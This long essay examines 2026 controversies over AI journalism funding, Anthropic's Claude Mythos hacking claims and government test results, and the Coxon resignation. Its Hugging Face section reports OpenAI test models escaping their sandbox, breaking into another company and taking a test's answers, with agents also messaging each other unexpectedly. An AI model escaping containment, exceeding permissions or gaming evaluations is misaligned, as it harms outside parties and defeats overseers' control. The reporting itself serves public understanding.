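The evidence that Acutus used AI to write its articles is strong. The site had published 94 articles in less than four months without naming a writer or editor. Johnston ran them all through Pangram, an AI-writing detector, which classified 69% as entirely AI-generated and another 28% as partly so. Detectors can be wrong, but the code the site sent to visitors' browsers supported the result. It contained a form for creating articles, with a button labeled "Generate Story Draft" and a space for questions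 that an "AI interviewer" should ask. Publicly accessible records also showed that someone typically pressed publish ten seconds after the last correction, and that the site had published 42 articles that an automated reviewer had marked as needing revision.

At least one real person, Harvard Business School professor Joseph Fuller, had answered the site's questions. He wrote on LinkedIn that he had been pleased to share his thoughts with what he took to be "a number of independent journalists."

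Johnston has much less evidence for his headline's claim that OpenAI's super PAC "appears to be funding" Acutus. He found only four Twitter posts linking to Acutus. Patrick Hynes, president of the public relations firm Novus Public Affairs, had written one and retweeted another. Acutus had quoted Hynes as a source, and several of its articles suited his firm's clients. Novus lists the Republican consulting firm Targeted Victory as a client. Targeted Victory's chief executive co-founded Leading the Future, the super PAC that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helps to fund.

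The link between Acutus and Novus is plausible, but the argument gets weaker at each step after that. The Guardian's argument connecting Sam Bankman-Fried to the speakers at Manifest has the same problem. Johnston cites no payment, contract or email. Only about 15% of the articles were about AI, and others favored drug companies, cryptocurrency and Republican Senate candidates. A public relations firm could have built the site for several clients, or to attract new ones. Johnston did write "if I'm right" in the article. The phrase "OpenAI's super PAC" is also imprecise, since Brockman's donations are his own and the company has tried to distance itself from the group. The Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against the big technology companies, acknowledges that the company has done this but calls it a lie.

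Futurism's *Pressing Matter* said the connection was "not a smoking gun," and Plagiarism Today's *AI-Generated News Site Tied to PR Firm* (2026) put the better-supported link to Novus in its headline. The Tech Oversight Project (2026) went further than Johnston, saying his research had "exposed that Leading the Future was behind a fake news site."

### How money could shape coverage

Neither Tani nor the Washington Examiner, which published a hostile review of the fellowship, gives an example of Tarbell ordering, changing or stopping a newsroom's story, the crudest way a funder could influence coverage. Tarbell has more direct power over Transformer, the publication it launched in-house, because no outside newsroom stands between Tarbell and the writers. Transformer has reported on the industry's super PACs, so its readers should know who owns it. OpenAI has the same kind of power over TBPN,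 whatever it has promised, because an owner can always close a show. Whoever runs Acutus can likewise control everything it publishes.

Tarbell has more influence over who becomes an AI reporter. It interviews candidates before any newsroom meets them, then trains those it accepts. It says it judges applicants on "journalistic excellence and understanding of AI, not ideological alignment," according to the Washington Examiner. But people in this field disagree about what it means to understand AI. Bender might think an applicant who believes in AGI has been fooled, while an interviewer who worries about AGI might think an applicant who dismisses it hasn't done the reading. In its fundraising appeal, the Tarbell Center said it wanted every major newsroom to have a team of reporters who thoroughly understand the dangers advanced AI might pose to society as a whole, which suggests that its idea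 of a well-informed reporter includes some concern about those risks. To find out whether it favors people who share its donors' views, someone would need to know what the rejected applicants thought.

The money could also affect which subjects get covered. The Washington Examiner reviewed the 2025 fellows' articles and found that AI safety and regulation were among the most common topics, but it didn't compare the articles with those of other AI reporters, who also cover these topics. Many of its examples are about harms that critics accuse the safety movement of neglecting, such as chatbots and eating disorders, deepfakes, cheating, biased models and data centers' energy use. This is some evidence that the money didn't steer fellows toward stories about extinction. The Examiner also points out that negative headlines attract more readers, which would give editors a reason to run negative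 stories even without donors.

It made a better point about budgets. NBC News announced major layoffs in October 2025, a month after its Tarbell fellow started. A newsroom that is cutting staff can get an AI reporter from Tarbell but not a courts reporter, so it will probably publish more about AI than it would have chosen to pay for, even if nobody interferes with a story. Tarbell is open about wanting more AI coverage, and hopes that newsrooms will treat AI with at least as much urgency as climate change.

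Some critics greatly exaggerate the funders' influence. *The Data Center Fear Factory and the Money That Quietly Runs It*, from the partisan newsletter Amuse on X, claims that a small donor network "sits astride the spigot" through which the public learns about AI. But researchers collected nearly 43,000 articles about AI from 27 countries, excluding those behind paywalls, and sixteen fellows can't control much of that coverage.

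The Examiner also mentioned The Argument, the outlet that published Kelsey Piper's criticism of Zitron. Open Philanthropy gave The Argument $1 million in June 2025 for journalism about "abundance, progress, and economic growth." The Examiner listed headlines critical of AI that The Argument had published since, but the grant did not necessarily lead to those articles. Readers of Piper's criticism may still want to know about the grant, although they can check the figures behind her main objections.

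Self-censorship is the hardest effect to detect because it leaves no article to examine. The Tarbell Center has funded some former fellows to stay at their newsrooms for another year, and a fellow who hopes for the same might hesitate to propose an investigation of Coefficient Giving. However, Tani found that fellows had published stories critical of both OpenAI and Anthropic, which has ties to Coefficient Giving. A stronger test would be whether fellows have investigated Tarbell's donors.

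A fair study would compare fellows' articles with those that other AI reporters at the same outlets wrote in the same months. Raters would score the articles for accuracy, sources and tone without knowing which ones the fellows wrote. Neither the Examiner's list of topics nor the Columbia Journalism Review's examples from TBPN provides such a comparison. Even a good study would not capture stories that nobody proposed.

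### The defense and the doubts

Crosson told Tani that Tarbell keeps "a strict firewall" between its funding and the fellows' work. He thought it telling that OpenAI was trying to discredit the reporting "instead of addressing the factual findings." He had a point, since OpenAI's complaint, as Tani described it, was about who had paid for the story, not its content. OpenAI declined to comment to Semafor. The company may still be right that readers deserve to know who funds a reporter, even if its reason for asking is selfish.

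Tarbell names donors who give more than $10,000 and asks partner newsrooms to disclose its support, according to Abu-Fadel. That request may not be enough, since NBC disclosed the institute's connection only after OpenAI complained, and a newsroom can easily overlook a donor who funds one of its reporters through Tarbell.

Tani also had doubts. He credited the fellows with "legitimately newsworthy scoops," some of them positive about AI. But he suggested that, with trust in the media so low, editors should think twice before taking in reporters paid by a group with an ideological view of the story. His concern is mainly about appearances, and he offered no example of a story that the money had distorted. He also noted that many outlets already earn commissions on products they recommend. Bajekal, speaking for Coefficient Giving, said that it had no involvement in coverage decisions and described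 its view of AI's risks as common sense.

Many critics of one side's funding say little about the other's. OpenAI began funding newspapers through Lenfest a year before it complained to NBC about an interested party paying for journalism, and it bought TBPN six months after the complaint. The two funding programs differ in that Tarbell pays people to report on the subject its donors care about, while Lenfest pays engineers. TBPN is a closer match to Tarbell, and OpenAI owns it. The Washington Examiner's review traced Tarbell's donors to effective altruism without mentioning that AI companies also fund journalism.

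The safety movement has a similar blind spot. Tarbell's new program will fund investigations of lobbying and campaign finance, but Abu-Fadel describes its focus there as the political influence of AI companies and groups aligned with them. A proposal to investigate lobbying by Tarbell's own donors would test how broadly it interprets that focus. Johnston had a personal stake in the Acutus story, since OpenAI had subpoenaed him too. One reader called his write-up "impressively thorough" but said he should disclose who he was and where his funding came from.

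## Claims that a model is too dangerous: Claude Mythos and the Hugging Face intrusion

Critics who ask who paid for an article similarly ask what a company gains by calling its own model dangerous. In 2023, critics found it hard to go beyond that question because nobody could test a warning about extinction. Two events in 2026 involved claims about hacking, which outsiders could check.

### The GPT-2 precedent

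In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a prompt with several paragraphs of fairly convincing text. OpenAI worried that people would use it for fake news, spam and impersonation, so it released only a small version. It then released larger versions and, that November, the full model, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. OpenAI had no product to sell at the time, but attention could still have helped it attract investors, and Microsoft invested $1 billion in it that July.

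Critics remember GPT-2 as a false alarm that made good publicity. Marcus pointed out in *The revenge of Claude Mythos* that several people behind the GPT-2 announcement, including Dario Amodei, had since moved to Anthropic, and he summed up their method as "scare, hype, release." The blogger Crawford made the same comparison more gently, conceding that safety may have been part of the story in 2019. The precedent is a fair reason to check the next warning carefully, but it is little evidence of whether that warning is true, since a program that writes plausible paragraphs and one that breaks into computers are dangerous in different ways.

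### What Anthropic announced and who gained

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it would not release the model to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes the model as better than "all but the most skilled humans" at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, the flaws that let attackers into software. Anthropic said that within a few weeks Mythos had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities that the software's developers didn't know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One, in the operating system OpenBSD, was 27 years old. Another was in a line of code in video software that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem.

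Anthropic gave the model to 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organizations that maintain important software, so that they could fix flaws in their software before attackers had similar tools. It added about 150 more organizations in June, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

Unlike the statement that AI executives signed in 2023, this warning came with a commercial sacrifice. Anthropic kept its best model off the general market for two months and promised up to $100 million in free use and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. The sacrifice was limited, however, because the free use presumably cost Anthropic less than its list price, and partners who used it up would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. In June the company released Claude Fable 5, a model of the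 same class with added safeguards, to the general public at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens.

The restriction may also have been good advertising. An article reposted by Low (2026) said that "nothing sparks a stronger desire than withholding," though it also called Mythos a real development that Anthropic was right to take seriously. ScheerPost (2026) called Mythos an example of doom marketing, arguing that a modest, slightly faulty helper can't justify a trillion-dollar valuation.

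Marcus noted that Anthropic's valuation jumped after the announcement, but its sales had risen sharply before then. According to a passage quoted in *Against Credulous AI Hype*, an essay on the EA Forum, Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion at the end of December to $30 billion three months later, and this became public the day before the Mythos announcement. Investors therefore had a good reason to pay more for Anthropic even without Mythos. Some partners, such as CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, also stood to gain because they sell protection against the kind of attack Anthropic was warning about.

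### The critics' reasons

Bruce Schneier, a well-known computer security writer, called the announcement "very much a PR play" in *On Anthropic’s Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing* (2026) and complained that reporters were breathlessly repeating the company's talking points. In an interview that month, *Claude Mythos Is Mostly “Marketing Hype”* (2026), he said many smaller models were just as capable.

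In *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown*, Marcus argued that the testers had made the model's job easier by turning off a protective layer, that freely downloadable models could already do a fair amount of the same work, and that Mythos was only incrementally better than its predecessors. He felt that "to a certain degree" "we were played," but still took the demonstration as proof that regulators needed to prepare.

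In *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, the computer scientist Cal Newport responded to a New York Times column by Thomas Friedman, who feared that if a tool like Mythos spread, any criminal or terrorist group could hack major infrastructure. Newport pointed out that Anthropic had described an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, in nearly the same terms, with "over 500" vulnerabilities instead of "thousands." Opus had scored 66.6% on a well-known benchmark and Mythos 83.1%, which he considered solid, incremental progress. But Mythos failed about half as often as Opus, so "incremental" slightly understates the improvement.

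The claim about small models relied heavily on one experiment. Stanislav Fort, a security researcher at AISLE, tested eight cheap models on a flaw that Anthropic had publicized, and all eight spotted it. Newport cited this alongside a similar report from the head of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. A reader replied under the article that the Hugging Face report was about AISLE's experiment, so Newport had counted it twice. The reader also quoted AISLE's caveat that the small models had received the faulty code directly, often with hints, and that their results were an upper bound on what they would manage alone.

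Mythos had to find the faulty code itself, which is most of the work in a program with hundreds of thousands of lines. AISLE thinks a well-designed system could narrow the search for a small model, but this experiment didn't test that. AISLE makes an AI tool for finding flaws, so it had a commercial reason to play Mythos down, as Anthropic had to play it up.

A criticism by Davi Ottenheimer, another security researcher, has held up better. In *The Boy That Cried Mythos*, he searched the 244-page system card, the technical document released with the model, for the thousands of vulnerabilities. He found the word "thousands" once, about something else. The cybersecurity section did not give a count of newly discovered flaws, a breakdown by severity or a rate of false alarms. Anthropic had good reason to withhold the details of unfixed flaws, but it could have published totals without helping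 an attacker.

Anthropic later gave some figures, and Ottenheimer broke them down. Mythos had reported 23,019 flaws and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. People had checked 1,752, and 90.6% of those were real. That makes almost 1,600 confirmed flaws, an impressive number but only about 7% of the total reported.

### Tests by the AI Security Institute

The AI Security Institute, a British government body, ran its own tests, so its results don't depend on Anthropic's account. Its main test in April was a simulated company network called The Last Ones. An attacker needs 32 steps to get from initial exploration to complete control of the network, which the institute estimates would take a person 20 hours. The table shows how models did on this network and two others. The figures come from the institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, its May results as quoted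 by Shah (2026) in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, and its December report on OpenAI's latest models.

| Reported in 2026 | Model | Simulated network | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Claude Opus 4.6 | The Last Ones | Average of 16 steps out of 32, never finished |
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | Average of 22 steps, finished 3 of 10 attempts |
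| April | Claude Mythos Preview | Cooling Tower | Never finished |
| May | A newer version of Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | Finished 6 of 10 attempts |
| May | A newer version of Mythos Preview | Cooling Tower | Finished 3 of 10 attempts |
| December | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | Finished every completed run |

Marcus could cite the average number of steps completed in April as evidence of incremental progress, and Anthropic could reply that no earlier model had finished. The institute called Mythos "a step up" in a field that was already improving quickly. Both sides had said roughly the same thing, though with alarm or sarcasm. The institute also warned that its test networks had no active defenders and that models faced no penalty for setting off alarms. It concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended networks that it already had access to.

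Some of the alarm also went beyond what tests had shown. For example, *How scary is Claude Mythos?*, a summary posted on the EA Forum, described an AI that "can break into almost any computer on Earth." *Against Credulous AI Hype*, written for the same audience, urged readers to treat model releases as advertising.

The pace of improvement is the bigger problem for the critics, because incremental progress is reassuring only if it's slow. In November 2025 the institute estimated that models' hacking abilities were doubling every eight months, and by February it had shortened this to 4.7 months. Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then beat even the faster trend, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model*. As Schneier and Marcus had suggested, Mythos was soon not the only model with such abilities, but the other was GPT-5.5, also one of the world's most advanced models,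 rather than one of the small, cheap ones.

By December the institute was using a much tougher network that had been hardened and had no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra took it over without help at a median cost of $168. The network still had no active defenders, the institute had switched off the models' safeguards, and a setup error had given the models extra access at the start.

OpenAI rates both Astra models "Critical" for hacking, a level it reserves for models that can, among other things, develop working attacks on many well-defended real systems without human help. The institute said its result supported the rating. But Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026) found that the model, though a meaningful risk to real systems, did not succeed against fully hardened targets, so testers don't entirely agree on the extent of these abilities.

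Tests of OpenAI's models support Anthropic's prediction that it would "not be long before such capabilities proliferate," but they can't show how dangerous Mythos was in April.

### What software maintainers found

Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in its Firefox browser that an early version of Mythos had identified, compared with 22 after an earlier scan with Opus 4.6. Mozilla was working with Anthropic, but a browser maker has little reason to exaggerate the number of flaws in its own product. Finding so many at once was new, but according to The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos*, Mozilla said it hadn't seen any bug that an elite human researcher couldn't have found.

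Schneier, who had been calling Mythos mostly marketing, described 271 as "an extraordinary number" in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (2026). He thought the technology would favor defenders if they could fix flaws and get the fixes to users quickly. One of his readers counted only three bugs in Firefox's release notes marked as found with Claude. The 271 figure may well be right, but outsiders had to rely on Mozilla for it.

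Daniel Stenberg's experience provides the critics' best evidence, along with some of the best evidence against them. He leads the development of curl, a data-transfer program used in nearly every phone, car and computer. Anthropic's project had offered him access to Mythos, but he never received it, so someone else ran the model on curl's code and sent him the report in May. The report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities, but his team accepted only one, of low severity. In *curl up 2026 summary* and other posts from that month, Stenberg (2026) concluded that the hype so far was "primarily marketing" and that Mythos didn't seem much better than earlier tools.

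He cautioned that this was only one project, and that other AI tools had already led to two or three hundred fixes in curl over the previous eight to ten months, so the easy bugs were gone. He also wrote that AI tools in general were significantly better at finding security flaws than anything before them, and that any project that hadn't used them would probably find a huge number. His complaint was about the fuss over one model, so his post doesn't support the claim that AI hacking is hype.

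By late May, curl was getting more than one security report a day, twice the 2025 rate, and Stenberg's wife was worried about his hours. The maintainers refused all reports in July to recover. In *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*, Stenberg (2026) then announced fixes, including one for curl's first high-severity flaw since 2023, but he didn't say whether AI had found the flaw.

In November a scanning service run by Anthropic sent curl 45 vulnerability reports. Stenberg reported in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that his team accepted five as vulnerabilities, classed 36 as ordinary bugs and rejected the other four. So 91% of the reports identified a real problem, but only 11% identified a vulnerability. The gap shows how much a company's totals can depend on what it counts, though curl had also recently raised its own standard for what counts as a vulnerability. Even so, by then curl had confirmed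 81 vulnerabilities in 2026, most of them minor, compared with nine published in all of 2025, according to stack.watch.

In June Marcus had mocked the April panic, noting that the world had not ended and that Mythos was suddenly safe to sell. The first point is weak, because Anthropic had restricted the model to prevent attacks, and two quiet months could mean either that the restriction worked or that it was unnecessary. As for the second, Anthropic had said in April that it wanted to release models of this class once it had better safeguards, but Marcus could still fairly ask whether two months was long enough to build them.

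### The break-in at Hugging Face

On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face reported that an AI agent had broken into its systems. The company didn't know which model was responsible, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Five days later, OpenAI (2026) said the models were its own.

OpenAI had been testing how well its models could hack, with their usual refusals reduced, in an environment meant to keep them off the open internet. The models escaped and broke into Hugging Face, which they had inferred might hold the answers to the test, and took them. One of the models was GPT-5.6 Sol, which came out that month, but a more capable research model did most of the hacking.

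The evidence for this is unusually good. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself and published a 23-page reconstruction. The supplier whose software the models had exploited to get out confirmed that it had fixed the flaw. OpenAI hired the security company CrowdStrike to help verify what happened, and arranged for two nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, to publish their own assessment of the models' behavior. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, called the story "wild" and didn't dispute it.

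Some of the coverage made the models sound rebellious. DW's headline, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026), attributes the phrase "went rogue" to OpenAI, but OpenAI's post doesn't use it. The post describes the models as "hyperfocused" on a narrow testing goal. Forlini (2026) reported in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that most of the agent's 17,600 actions failed, and that whenever the agent tried a destructive command on Hugging Face's cloud systems, it only simulated the result. The break-in wasn't harmless, but it looks more like reckless cheating than an attack.

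Forlini also reported that Hugging Face first tried to fight the intrusion with Anthropic's models, but their safeguards blocked much of the work, so it switched to a Chinese model that anyone can download. In April, Willison had written in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing* (2026) that restricting Mythos "sounds necessary to me." In July, he thought the incident made the strongest case yet that unequal access to models was hurting defenders. He could reasonably hold both views, since a restriction can keep a tool from both criminals and the people they attack.

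### Hype or negligence

Claims Journal's *OpenAI Models Hacked Another Company's Systems by Mistake* (2026) reported new calls for restrictions on AI. According to the Columbia Journalism Review, state and federal lawmakers from both parties wanted investigations or legal action. In September, there were more hacks by AI agents, and a former Anthropic researcher warned of extinction. In *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'*, technology journalist Bode (2026) called the resulting news cycle a "work of fiction." Bode argued that such stories help companies overstate what their software can do, win laws that protect them from competition, and distance executives from their bad choices.

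Bode was attacking claims about sentient software and human extinction, and he didn't deny that the hacks had happened. But he included software having "slipped its leash" among the claims he called documentably false, and in July OpenAI's models had done roughly that. His suspicion that companies exaggerate also fits this case poorly. OpenAI's admission was partly an advertisement, since it mentioned "state-of-the-art cyber capabilities" and invited security teams to apply for access, but OpenAI didn't invent the evidence. Hugging Face had reported the break-in before it knew whose model was involved.

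Bode's point about executives is much stronger, and it leads to the other criticism, that OpenAI was negligent. The phrase "rogue AI" makes a company's failure to contain its own experiment sound like the machine's decision. The charge of negligence also implies that the danger was real, because poor containment would hardly have mattered if the models had been bad at hacking. Critics who call the models overhyped therefore give up some of their best grounds for blaming the company.

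Forlini wrote that if OpenAI didn't know what its agents were doing, its ability to monitor them responsibly was in doubt. In its first post, OpenAI said its security team had discovered the activity internally. But Forlini, citing Reuters, reported that employees began to see the signs only on the weekend of July 18, after Hugging Face had disclosed the intrusion and five days after the attack had ended. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told reporters that models had become capable in so many ways that it was possible to lose track of any particular capability.

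OpenAI was also selective in what it disclosed. On July 28 it said that no models "planned for upcoming release" had taken part in the break-in. That was accurate, but it didn't cover GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale. Forlini took the statement to mean that none of the models involved had been intended for the public. More seriously, OpenAI's July posts left out two earlier warnings that its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* later described. In May, agents had used the same supplier's software to communicate with one another in ways OpenAI didn't expect. In early July, days before the break-in, agents had compromised that software and caused an outage.

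## The coverage of Jacob Coxon's resignation in September 2026

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, wrote on X that he had left Anthropic. He had worked there, and before that at OpenAI, on pretraining, the long first stage in which a language model learns from huge amounts of text. His resignation put human extinction back in the headlines less than two months after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. Most of the industry's best-known critics thought his warning was wrong or beside the point. They disagreed about whom it helped, and some misreported what he had said.

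### Seven posts

In the first of his seven posts, Coxon accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives." In another, he wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade." He denied that this was a marketing stunt and said that executives choose sensible-sounding words for the press but privately admit they are afraid.

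TechSpot (2026) quoted Coxon's explanation of why the companies keep going. He wrote that many people at OpenAI had not "deeply internalized the civilizational stakes." People at Anthropic understood the stakes, he wrote, but believed that they had to get there first because nobody else would act responsibly. Stanciuc (2026) pointed out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Coxon thought the companies' safety work was too weak for the pressure they were under, not that it was fake.

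Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all*, complained that Coxon had not said what anyone should do about the danger. But Coxon had suggested that preventing a catastrophe might take "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities," though few of Forlini's readers could do much to bring that about.

Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *‘Gambling with our lives’*, that the posts had reached more than 100 million people overnight. But X counts views, and one person can view a post several times. The first post had 169 million views by September 13, according to the blogger paddo (2026) in *I Agree With Jacob*. The post with the line about killing us all had far fewer. It had 24.1 million when Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduced it on September 10, and 26.3 million three days later, when Merchant (2026) reproduced it in *AI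 may “kill all humans,” industry leaders say*. Most of its views on X therefore came within two days, and much of its later spread was through newspapers and television.

### The replies from inside the companies

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (research on getting AI systems to do what people intend), replied to Coxon within hours. "Jacob is correct here," he wrote, putting the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best but said it had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to have one. He also said that current models posed little risk, according to TechSpot. He worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the building of better AI, which then speeds up the next round.

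Coxon wrote about the end of the decade, roughly 2030, while Hubinger's ten-year estimate runs to 2036. Paddo merged the two timeframes in a summary, writing that Hubinger put the chance of extinction at over 10% "this decade," which makes his estimate sound much more alarming than it was.

Other insiders soon spoke out too. Joe Benton, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate," and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that it was a time for extreme caution. By September 10, Zeteo had listed nine experts who gave similar warnings.

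These replies are good evidence for Coxon's main claim about what people at the companies believe. They don't show how many believe it, because employees who agreed with him had more reason to post than those who thought he was being silly. Coxon had said that many people at OpenAI didn't take the stakes to heart. Merchant nonetheless summarized him as saying that almost everyone at the big AI companies thinks their technology could kill every human. Hubinger's 10% is a personal estimate, for which he published no calculation.

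Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, responded on Saturday, September 12, with a letter, "We Must Pace the Frontier," which called for AI companies to slow down. The next day, according to paddo, he told CNN, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him." In paddo's view, this agreement "cost nothing and changed nothing." Coxon had raised the possibility of a ban, while Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress."

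Coxon was kinder about the letter, calling it "a substantial step towards what I was talking about" in an interview for ABC News' *Former Anthropic, OpenAI employee sounds alarm over AI development pace* (2026). Paddo's contrast between the two proposals is accurate, but one day was too soon to tell whether the letter would change anything.

The companies' official responses fit poorly with the idea that they wanted the publicity. Anthropic told CBS that it had some of the strongest safeguards in the industry, and OpenAI declined to comment to three outlets. Companies hoping to profit from the fear would have had little reason to play it down. Amodei's remark to CNN is easier to read as marketing, since both companies were preparing to go public, but he had been saying similar things for years.

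### From X to national television

According to paddo, The Wall Street Journal published an exclusive interview with Coxon 18 minutes before his thread appeared. On September 9 the BBC's *Newsnight* asked Geoffrey Hinton about Hubinger's estimate, which he called "not unreasonable." The presenter, Victoria Derbyshire, replied, "Wow. Oh my god." Two days later the celebrity news site TMZ published *A.I. Researcher Jacob Coxon Reveals When Robots Could Wipe Out the Human* (2026). On September 13 Coxon appeared on ABC's Sunday political program, *This Week*, and he later went on Fox News.

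Politicians reacted just as quickly. Senator Ted Cruz, who in 2024 had accused the Biden administration of overregulating AI, called the risk "scary as hell." Senator Bernie Sanders said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence, though he had already been working on one. In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for an international treaty.

The speed is puzzling because Coxon's message was old. In *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, Lichtenberg (2026) counted at least four earlier resignations or joint statements at leading AI companies since 2023, most by people more senior than Coxon. When Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, complaining that safety had taken second place to "shiny products," his post got 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma's warning that the world was in peril, made when he left Anthropic in February 2026, got about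 one million.

Lichtenberg thought the audience had changed. In February and March 2026, polls found majority opposition to data centers for the first time. By September, 64% of people in a Reuters/Ipsos survey disliked how fast companies were building them, and 77% worried about their electricity bills. People who already resented the industry were readier to believe the worst of it. Merchant (2026), in *The politics and possibilities of ‘AI could kill us all’*, gave much the same explanation and also pointed to a year of headlines about AI models going rogue.

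Paddo instead attributed the spread of Coxon's post to Hubinger and others confirming it. That may be part of the reason, since earlier resignations had mostly met with silence. But the post was already spreading when the confirmations came, and popular posts attract more replies, so it is hard to separate cause from effect.

Chance may have mattered too. Lichtenberg described what the scholars Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade, in which people find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it, and so repeat it themselves. A cascade can spread true and false claims equally easily, so the number of views is not evidence that Coxon was right or that he knew more than Leike did.

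### Who the critics thought was behind it

On September 12, Merchant answered readers who had been asking him whether AI was going to kill them. He said no and told them to worry about the AI companies, which he described as building engines of "mass surveillance, extraction, and automation." In his view, AI systems had hacked companies and drawn up lists of people to kill only because people "programmed, calibrated, and directed them to."

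That is a good argument about who should take the blame, but it is inaccurate about Hugging Face, because nobody had directed OpenAI's models to break in. People who fear losing control of AI worry about this kind of gap between what a company asks for and what its system does.

In 2023 Merchant had accused Sam Altman of using apocalyptic talk as marketing, and he still thought the industry did this. But unlike most other critics, he saw an opportunity. He suggested that because so much of what the technology companies do is bad enough already, the fear of extinction might help fuel the movement against them. The day after his essay, he published an interview with Naomi Klein and Astra Taylor that opened with the question of why people who think their product could kill everyone keep building it.

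Karl Bode blamed the press in his September 24 column, writing that Coxon had offered "zero evidence" and that the news cycle ran on chief executives' baseless remarks and one young man's "vibes." He complained that the New York Times had presented the resignation as a brave rebellion that would "change everything," and he predicted that it would change nothing. He has a point about the word "whistleblower," which several outlets used, because a whistleblower normally reveals something and Coxon released no documents. Coxon told Mills (2026), in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors but was afraid that it would.

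Bode was less fair when he used Coxon's appearance on Fox News against him. Coxon had praised President Trump as a dealmaker and agreed with him that predictions of climate doom were "overplayed." Those remarks might make people doubt Coxon's judgment on climate policy, but they have no bearing on whether he accurately described what his colleagues believed, and several of them had confirmed his account.

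Bender and colleagues called the panic "ultimately the narrative of Big Tech" in their September 17 reading list for anxious readers. They blamed a subculture in the industry that believes it is building a "machine god," and were dismayed that politicians who should know better were falling for it. The list includes an essay arguing that models don't go rogue and an interview about the security claims for Mythos, but most of it concerns the history and ideology of the people giving the warnings. Readers would understand much better why AI researchers might come to expect a catastrophe, but would need other sources to judge whether the researchers were right.

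Bender and her co-authors' description of the panic also doesn't explain how the industry's investors reacted. On September 11, the four venture capitalists who host *All-In*, a popular accelerationist podcast, released an episode called "AI Kills Everybody or Doomer Psyop?" (A psyop, or psychological operation, is a covert campaign to change what people think.) David Sacks, a close ally of Trump, complained that Coxon had offered no new evidence and that "this is all just vibes." He thought the groups behind such warnings wanted to create a federal department of AI. Chamath Palihapitiya suggested that Coxon was part of a broad effort to sink the industry, according to the Columbia Journalism Review.

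Sacks and Bode used the same word to make the same objection, but Sacks thought the alarm was an attack on the AI companies and Bode thought it served them. Coxon's proposal fits Sacks's view a little better, since a ban on improving models would hurt any company that sells better ones. But there is little evidence of a plot. Skeptics pointed to the timing of the Journal's interview and to three accounts concerned with AI policy that shared the thread within 15 minutes. Paddo reasonably attributes the timing to an ordinary press embargo, in which a newspaper agrees to hold a story until a set time. Arranging an interview in advance is somewhat at odds with Coxon's remark on ABC that he "wasn't actually hoping for any big response," though 169 million views might surprise anyone.

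### The split on the left

Richard Seymour's essay *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (Jacobin, 2026) is the most detailed of the critical replies. Seymour called the warnings criti-hype, but he accepted that Coxon and Hubinger meant what they said. He argued that the companies' belief in the danger is also their excuse, because they reason that if someone is going to build a superintelligence, conscientious people had better build it first. Coxon had described Anthropic in almost the same way.

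Seymour's main argument was that a language model has no more internal goals than a thermostat. He described it as a fixed mathematical function and said that researchers who talk about its goals are only describing regularities in its output. In the usual story of an AI catastrophe, which he traced to Nick Bostrom, a system picks up an unintended goal during training and then has a reason to avoid being switched off, gather resources and hide what it is doing. Seymour argued that this story relies on an unstated shift from describing regularities to treating them as real causes that can produce further goals.

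This is a useful warning against careless language, but a system can still do damage by reliably acting as if it had a goal, whatever is going on inside it. Seymour could correctly call the Hugging Face break-in a regularity of output, but the break-in would still have happened. His argument works better against the later steps of the story, since nothing about the break-in suggests that a model would go on to want humans gone.

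He also called Hubinger's reply an "officially sanctioned, even approved" statement, but cited no evidence that Anthropic had approved it. Hubinger had written that he "personally" thought the risk was above 10%. He had also said that his employer lacked a plan, which a publicity department would be unlikely to approve.

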